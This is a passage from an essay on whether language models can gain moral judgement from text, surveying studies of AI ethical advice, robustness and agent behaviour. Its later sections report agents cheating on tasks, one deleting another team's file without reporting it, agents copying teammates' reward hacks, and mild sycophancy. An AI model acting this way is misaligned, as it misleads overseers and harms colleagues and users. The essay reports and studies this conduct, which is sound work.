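Cheng and Cotterell also tested the theorem on real language. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious. The researchers took about 900,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which had a pronoun missing, and trained a program to work out the right pronoun from a language model's internal state. The theorem limited accuracy to about 93%. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", got 85%, and the models did little better. Models that had also trained on images had no real advantage, because they were not given the television footage. All the models were small, and Cheng and Cotterell expect larger ones to get closer to the limit.

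The proof is sound but narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers a single utterance with no chance to ask a question, and "context" includes the earlier conversation as well as the room. A memoir is mostly context in this sense. A writer may spend two hundred pages on her father's habits before he says he wants to go home, and by then her readers know quite well what he means. The 25% ceiling also applies to people, so a nurse with forty years' experience who received only those five words in a text message would do no better.

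This is a practical problem for anyone who gives advice from a distance. The daughter may describe her father to a friend on the phone, or to a language model, and leave out that he refuses the home only when his son is there. A wiser adviser can't work this out from what she said, but can ask who was in the room when her father refused.

### Text as a record of the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that text alone can't teach meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give her useful advice.

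Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, reply that this octopus has just read too little. If it had spent twenty years connected to the transatlantic internet cable, it might well have a reasonable suggestion about the bear. People use language to record what has happened to them and what they know, so learning from language is a way of learning about the world. Later results mostly support this. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that researchers could extract clear information about human perception from models trained on text.

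Sahlgren and Carlsson also deny that understanding is a single thing that a learner either has or lacks. Someone might understand the instruction "perform a backflip and land in a split" well enough to write an essay on acrobatics, to point out the gymnast who is doing it, or to do it herself. They agree that no language model could do a backflip just from reading about it, but they see no reason in principle why one couldn't master the language as well as a person does.

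The debate is partly out of date, because the most capable models no longer learn from text alone. As Cheng and Cotterell point out, developers also train them on people's judgements of their answers, and many models learn from images too. In *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, Lee and Lim (2024) found that several text-only models did little better than guessing at tasks such as telling which sentences contained a capital letter. They suspected that such tasks required senses. GPT-4o, which had also trained on images, got about 80% right, though they couldn't fully explain why.

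The learner who has only text is therefore an idealisation. It helps us work out what text can teach, but it no longer describes the leading systems, which also practise on tasks and get feedback. A model can get the result of running a program it wrote about as quickly as the wheelwright sees the effect of a stroke. Decisions about care homes bring no comparable feedback, so this training makes up for the missing experience mainly where results are quick and easy to check.

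### Is moral judgement more like talk or practice?

In physics, talking about the work is easy to distinguish from doing it. Collins could discuss a detector, but somebody else had to get it to work. It is harder to say whether moral judgement belongs with the talking or the doing.

A volunteer who has listened to callers on a carers' helpline for ten years, but has never looked after a parent herself, would probably do well in an imitation game against people who have. She knows which fears usually pass, and that a caller who asks about fees may really be asking for permission. The daughter would be sensible to ring her, and might get better advice from her than from a neighbour who has moved one parent and thinks every case is like his.

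In much of moral life, people describe a situation in words, ask what to do and get an answer in words. Juries and hospital ethics committees work this way too. Even carrying out the decision often involves talking, since the daughter will have to tell her father, persuade her brother and perhaps apologise to them both. Fluency should therefore take someone further in ethics than in physics or gymnastics.

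But the volunteer hears about a situation only after the caller has noticed something and found words for it. The daughter at the kitchen table has to do both herself, while her father is shouting and she wants to leave the room. Then she has to say the right thing when he can take it in, and keep her temper if he can't. This is much closer to the wheelwright's work than to a discussion of it. Unless Whitcomb is right to leave action out of wisdom, the volunteer could be an excellent adviser and still have much to learn when her own father falls ill.

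The judges in Collins's game knew physics, so sounding like a physicist was decent evidence of understanding it. Passing for a carer is weaker evidence of good judgement, because carers can be wrong about what they owe their parents. A volunteer who passes may have learned carers' excuses along with their reasons, and so may a reader of memoirs or a language model trained on what carers wrote. To find out whether the volunteer or the model judges well, someone has to examine their actual judgements.

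## Moral judgement learned from text: what tests of language models show

The daughter has read a hundred accounts of families like hers. A large language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, including memoirs, carers' forums, novels, court judgments and many advice columns. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, thinks this gives models a "superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations", since a person can learn from only so many books and social experiences.

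If reading about other people's lives is enough for good judgement, language models should have it. If their judgement is poor, that might show what reading leaves out, but only if the problem comes from the reading and not from something their developers did later.

### What comes from the record and what comes later

When a finished model gives good advice, every stage of its training could have contributed: predicting written text, learning from people's ratings of its answers, and practising on tasks that a program can score.

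Some moral knowledge does seem to come from learning to predict text. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, a 2025 paper, reports that Schramowski and colleagues found a "moral direction" inside models such as GPT-3, which matches how acceptable people find various phrases. OpenAI built the original GPT-3 in 2020 by training it only to predict text. Models also seem to absorb the outlook of the people who wrote the text. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from a research group at the Australian National University, describes a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which models trained on English stressed personal autonomy, while models trained on Chinese put family and social harmony first. The two kinds of model could easily give different answers about whether a father may refuse a care home.

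A model's later training also matters a great deal. MINT Lab summarises a 2025 study in which Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models over 10,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the person asking in 86.9%. Both models had presumably trained on much the same internet text, so the difference probably came largely from their later training.

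Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, compared two versions of GPT-3.5 from 2022, davinci-002 and the more heavily tuned davinci-003. They gave both models, and 30 people, dilemmas in which someone could do harm to prevent a greater harm. In some, the person acts at a distance, for instance by diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In others, the person has to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. People endorsed harm at a distance more often. Measured relative to the spread of answers, the gap between the two kinds of dilemma was 0.7 for people, 2.2 for davinci-002 and 12.1 for davinci-003. A gap of 12 means that the model gave nearly the same answers every time. Garcia and colleagues suspect that davinci-003's responses varied less because developers had tuned it towards socially accepted answers.

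The raters who shape a model in this way give it another kind of testimony. Their training adds more opinions about advice but very little about the results of following it, because a rater who approves of an answer about a move to a care home, for example, never finds out how the move went.

### The chatbot and the columnist

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times Magazine* column. In a 2025 paper, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared his advice with GPT-4o's. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In a separate experiment, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary people.

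GPT-4o might have seen some of those columns in training. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style wouldn't give it away. In late 2023, they asked 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 experts from universities and the clergy to judge the advice without knowing who had written it.

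When participants rated one piece of advice at a time, they found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's. When they saw both and had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The preference was clearest among the people recruited online, who picked GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their preference could be due to chance.

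This is a good result for a system that has never had a family or a job. The dilemmas were new to it, so it can't have been repeating Appiah's answers. If the experts saw little wrong with the advice, it was probably at least sensible. On Whitcomb's view of wisdom, which leaves out acting on what one knows, reliably giving advice like this would be most of what wisdom requires.

But approval is poor evidence that the adviser understands the problem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Scientific American also quotes, points out that Appiah may have thought hard about an answer that a hurried rater dislikes. Raters may also be responding to the prose. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. The participants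 rated the model's evaluations as better. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, notes that the human answers came from undergraduates and argues that style explains the preference. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers behind the study comparing GPT-4 with Appiah, conceded to Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good.

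People's approval of advice also depends on who they think wrote it. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 72.6% of the 642 participants said before reading any advice that they wanted it from a human expert. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. Garcia and colleagues asked 153 people to guess whether a person or a model had written each answer, and paid them for correct guesses. They guessed correctly 64% of the time in the comparison with davinci-002 and 71% in the comparison with davinci-003. In the most personal dilemmas, like the footbridge, they agreed more with the models' answers than with people's. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not that belief was correct. The study came out in August 2026, but its models were already four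 years old, so the detection rates are weak evidence about current systems.

Even a fair rater would see only one answer to one letter. The best test of Hills's six abilities is to change a detail and see whether the advice changes with it, and nobody did this. The letters also make the adviser's job easier, because their writers have already noticed a moral problem and picked out the facts that seem to matter.

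### Burying the facts

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models released in 2024 and early 2025 could identify what matters morally in a scenario: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. For each scenario, the model had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. People without philosophical training did the same. Raters then compared pairs of responses without being told the sources.

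In the first experiment, the 12 scenarios came from published collections, and 590 raters judged the responses. None of the models did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better than people on four. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios without morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. The daughter's case, written this way, might be a rambling email about bus times, the new boiler and a brochure, with a passing mention that her father says no only when his son is there.

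This time three of the six models were significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score of −0.35 on a scale where the human responses scored 0. These scores are log-odds, so the chance that a rater would prefer Claude's list to a person's is

1 / (1 + e^0.35) ≈ 0.41.

In the first experiment the same calculation gives Claude about 53%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell to about 45% and 47%. But once the models had their lists of features, they were about as good as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

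The result fits an earlier finding, by Chlapanis and colleagues, that models have a good deal of information about feelings but often leave it out of their answers unless asked. It also fits Murdoch's view that much of morality consists in seeing what is there. However, unlike the old scenarios, the new ones hid the relevant facts and couldn't have been in the models' training data, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from each difference. The human opponents were also stronger than average, because the researchers had picked the best of several responses to each scenario.

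Ordinary people did the rating in both experiments, so Marcus's objection applies here too. Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and the raters thought them no better than anyone else. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters, which is quite possible, or it does help and the raters couldn't tell.

GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people even when the facts were buried. (GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since the researchers used it to rewrite the scenarios.) So the test shows that a model can do well on tidy cases and still be bad at untidy ones, but it doesn't show that models in general can't learn from text what matters. All six models are now old, and the experiment is well worth repeating with current ones.

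### Reasons for either answer

Most tests of models' moral judgement assess only the verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. In 52, researchers compared the model's judgements with a reference answer, usually what people had said. Only 33 papers required the model to justify its verdict, only three tested whether it could tell when it needed more information, and by the survey's count only one required it to find the relevant details in a raw stream of events.

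Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a model's reasoning rather than whether its verdicts match people's. Reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, so there may be no correct verdict to match. A model that matches people's answers may also be matching their mistakes. Kilov and colleagues compare this to arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would reproduce errors such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers bigger.

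Models seem less impressive when tests examine their reasoning. For MoReBench, a 2025 test that MINT Lab describes, experts wrote over 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. Models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 41.5% of those about reasoning logically. In an earlier study, Nunes and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 which values they endorsed, then had them judge particular cases. The stated values explained 1% to 10% of the variation in the models' judgements, compared with 17% to 38% for people. These models seem to have learned how people talk about values and judge cases, but not much about how the two are connected.

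But reasons can mislead as well. In a hard case, both sides have reasonable arguments, and a fluent writer can defend whichever answer she has already chosen. Catching this requires presenting the same case in different ways and checking whether the answer changes.

Older systems failed such tests badly. Delphi, which researchers trained in 2021 on crowdsourced moral judgements, labelled genocide as wrong but as okay "if it creates jobs". *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* reprints this example.

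*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, published by Tennant, Henke and colleagues in June 2026, describes a much larger test of four recent models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The researchers began with 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. Each dilemma had one reason for an action and one against it. They used the dilemmas to generate 48,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked what to do. Another model scored the advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

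One of the changes that shouldn't have made any difference, the user talking about the weather, didn't alter any model's advice. When the user added something relevant, the advice moved in the right direction, by up to 0.66 points. For example, if a model had told someone to expose a resort's unethical practices, the user might object that there was no WiFi and only two hours left before leaving. A model that had only memorised verdicts would probably not have adjusted its advice in this way.

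But when the user gave the reasons in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to whichever came last. Reversing the order switched the recommendation between yes and no in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in two messages instead of one switched it in 10% to 24%. The daughter might therefore get different advice depending on whether she first told a model that her father had left the gas on or that he had begged to stay.

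The models were also mildly sycophantic. When users first said what they thought they should do, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards that view by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 did not move significantly. Tennant and colleagues also found more language that seemed designed to justify the user's preference, so the models were adjusting their reasons as well as their verdicts.

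Tennant and colleagues count any such shift as a flaw, which may be too strict. Lee, Robson and Sinclair suggested that another person's moral verdict can be a reason to reconsider one's own, and the user presumably knows things about the situation that she hasn't mentioned, so it could be sensible to give her opinion a little weight. The order effects are much harder to excuse.

Even so, they may not be a result of learning from text. The dilemmas were closely balanced, so minor influences could change the answer, and people who have lived full lives also tend to be swayed by what they heard last. No people took the test, so we can't tell from it whether the models were worse than a typical friend. The daughter can partly protect herself by asking twice, with the facts in a different order, and distrusting the advice if it changes.

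### Knowing better

Practical wisdom also includes acting on one's judgement. Snoswell and colleagues think models' understanding of morality far exceeds their moral behaviour, and call the difference a "capability overhang". Developers increasingly use models as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so researchers can observe what models do as well as what they recommend.

The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat, which means passing a task's checks without doing the job properly or by overstepping a limit. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives each model's average over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok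 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, the range of uncertainty is 1.2% to 7.8%. But uncertainty of that size could not explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Any of these models could probably explain why it is wrong to delete a colleague's work and say nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash may therefore resemble Dishaw's hedge fund manager, who can say exactly why his plan is wrong but doesn't treat that as a reason to drop it. But some agents may instead fail to recognise that they are cheating, much as Peter failed to recognise sexism. In July 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that models asked about their own attempts to cheat described them as wrong less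 than half the time, perhaps sometimes because they had misunderstood what was allowed.

Differences in later training and capability probably explain much more of the range in scores than differences in what the models have read. The best and worst of these models presumably trained on broadly similar text. Two of Google's own models are more than 50 points apart, and it is hard to believe that one has read so much less about honesty than the other.

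Agents also pick up conduct from examples they come across while working. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing that a teammate had, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with no examples to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

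This is worrying for anyone who hopes that readers will learn from other people's mistakes. Polybius assumed that readers who recognise an error will avoid it. Vaid's agents were shown what someone had done and that it had been rejected, but they mostly did it anyway. They may have used the example as information about what was possible and given the label little weight. The written record also contains many accounts of bad behaviour, often followed by a sentence condemning it.

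### Bringing up a model on stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed in 2016 that artificial agents could learn human values from stories. They worried that a robot sent to collect a prescription might steal the medicine because that was the quickest way to get it. Their system, Quixote, used many short stories describing an ordinary trip to the pharmacy to work out the usual steps, such as queuing and paying. It then rewarded a simple agent for behaving like the people in the stories.

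People who were asked to describe the whole errand included steps, such as paying, that memoirists would find too obvious to mention. But the agent learned only to follow a familiar sequence. It could not have learned from these stories to leave the queue if the pharmacist fainted.

Language models can learn from stories less rigidly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI systems. The models chose harmful actions more often when documents in which AIs behave badly were added, while adding documents in which AIs behave well cut the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened the effect, but much of it remained.

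The characters in those documents were AIs, like the learner. This recalls the experiment in which young children shared more after a picture book about generous people, but not after the same story about animals. Perhaps a learner has to recognise itself in a story before it applies the lesson. If so, writing about people may teach a model a lot about how people should behave but rather little about how it should behave. However, Tice and colleagues mostly measured what the models chose in written scenarios, rather than what an agent does when it runs short of disk space.

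Anthropic relies on the accumulated record of human culture, history, philosophy and practice more openly than most companies. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the character it wants its model Claude to have. In it, Anthropic calls that record a far better ethical resource than anything the company could write itself. It also emphasises ethical practice more than theory, and wants Claude to be able to weigh considerations quickly and sensibly in a live decision, an aim Aristotle would have recognised, though perhaps not the method.

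This is Anthropic's hope, so it isn't evidence that the record is enough, and the company doesn't act as if it were. It wrote the constitution partly to train Claude on it, which would be unnecessary if predicting what people have written already produced good character. A reader of a record that contains both *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *Gone with the Wind* needs some other way to know which of them to learn from. Aristotle made the same objection to the sophists' collections of laws.

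### Learning from results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that agents can no longer rely on people's words and will have to learn mainly from their own experience, by acting in the world over long periods and observing what happens. A system that imitates people can inherit their errors and will struggle to discover anything they don't know. Silver and Sutton also object to training on people's ratings, because the raters judge an action before it has had any effects.

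Their argument is close to the wheelwright's, and the weakness they describe is real. Someone who rates a model's advice about dementia can't know whether the father was happier in the spring. A system that advised 10,000 families and followed them all for two years would learn from people who never write memoirs as well as from those who do. No human adviser has had experience like that, and it could correct much of the bias in the record.

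But a system that learned from results would have to know which ones were good. In mathematics, a program can check the proof. After a father moves to a care home, the easiest things to measure are falls, hospital admissions and whether the family complains, and a system that learned from those might recommend locking the doors. If he is safe, clean and miserable, someone still has to judge whether the move was a success, and people learn to make that judgement partly from each other. Silver and Sutton would let people report how things turned out for them, but a man with late dementia may be unable to.

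Experience can teach the wrong lesson, as when a man learns from one break-up never to trust anyone. When developers reward an agent for passing a test, it may learn to pass by any means that works, including cheating. Faisal reports that Anthropic research published in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. Those models had acted, seen results and adjusted, as the defenders of experience recommend, but they learned the wrong lesson because their training rewarded cheating.

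Learning from text doesn't explain everything that language models get wrong. Still, a sceptic can fairly say that their judgement is fluent secondhand knowledge. Raters like the advice, but it can depend on which fact came last, and some of the models missed important facts that nobody had pointed out. Practical wisdom has to be reliable, so a system that reverses its verdict in a fifth of cases when two messages change order doesn't have it.

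Yet not everything these systems do is secondhand. Peter the plagiarism student could repeat his teacher's reasons but not use them. GPT-4, however, gave useful advice on dilemmas that nobody had written about when it was trained, and the four models in the June test ignored the weather and changed their advice when relevant facts changed. These models have at least some of the abilities that make up moral understanding on Hills's account, though not reliably, and they learned much of what this requires from text.

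Only some models show the failures that are the sceptic's best examples. Three of the six models missed the buried facts, but the other three did about as well as people. One agent cheats in most of its runs, and another in fewer than one in a hundred. If one text-trained model avoids a failure, learning from text doesn't make that failure inevitable. But the successes don't prove that text is enough, because all these models had further training, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what they learned from it.
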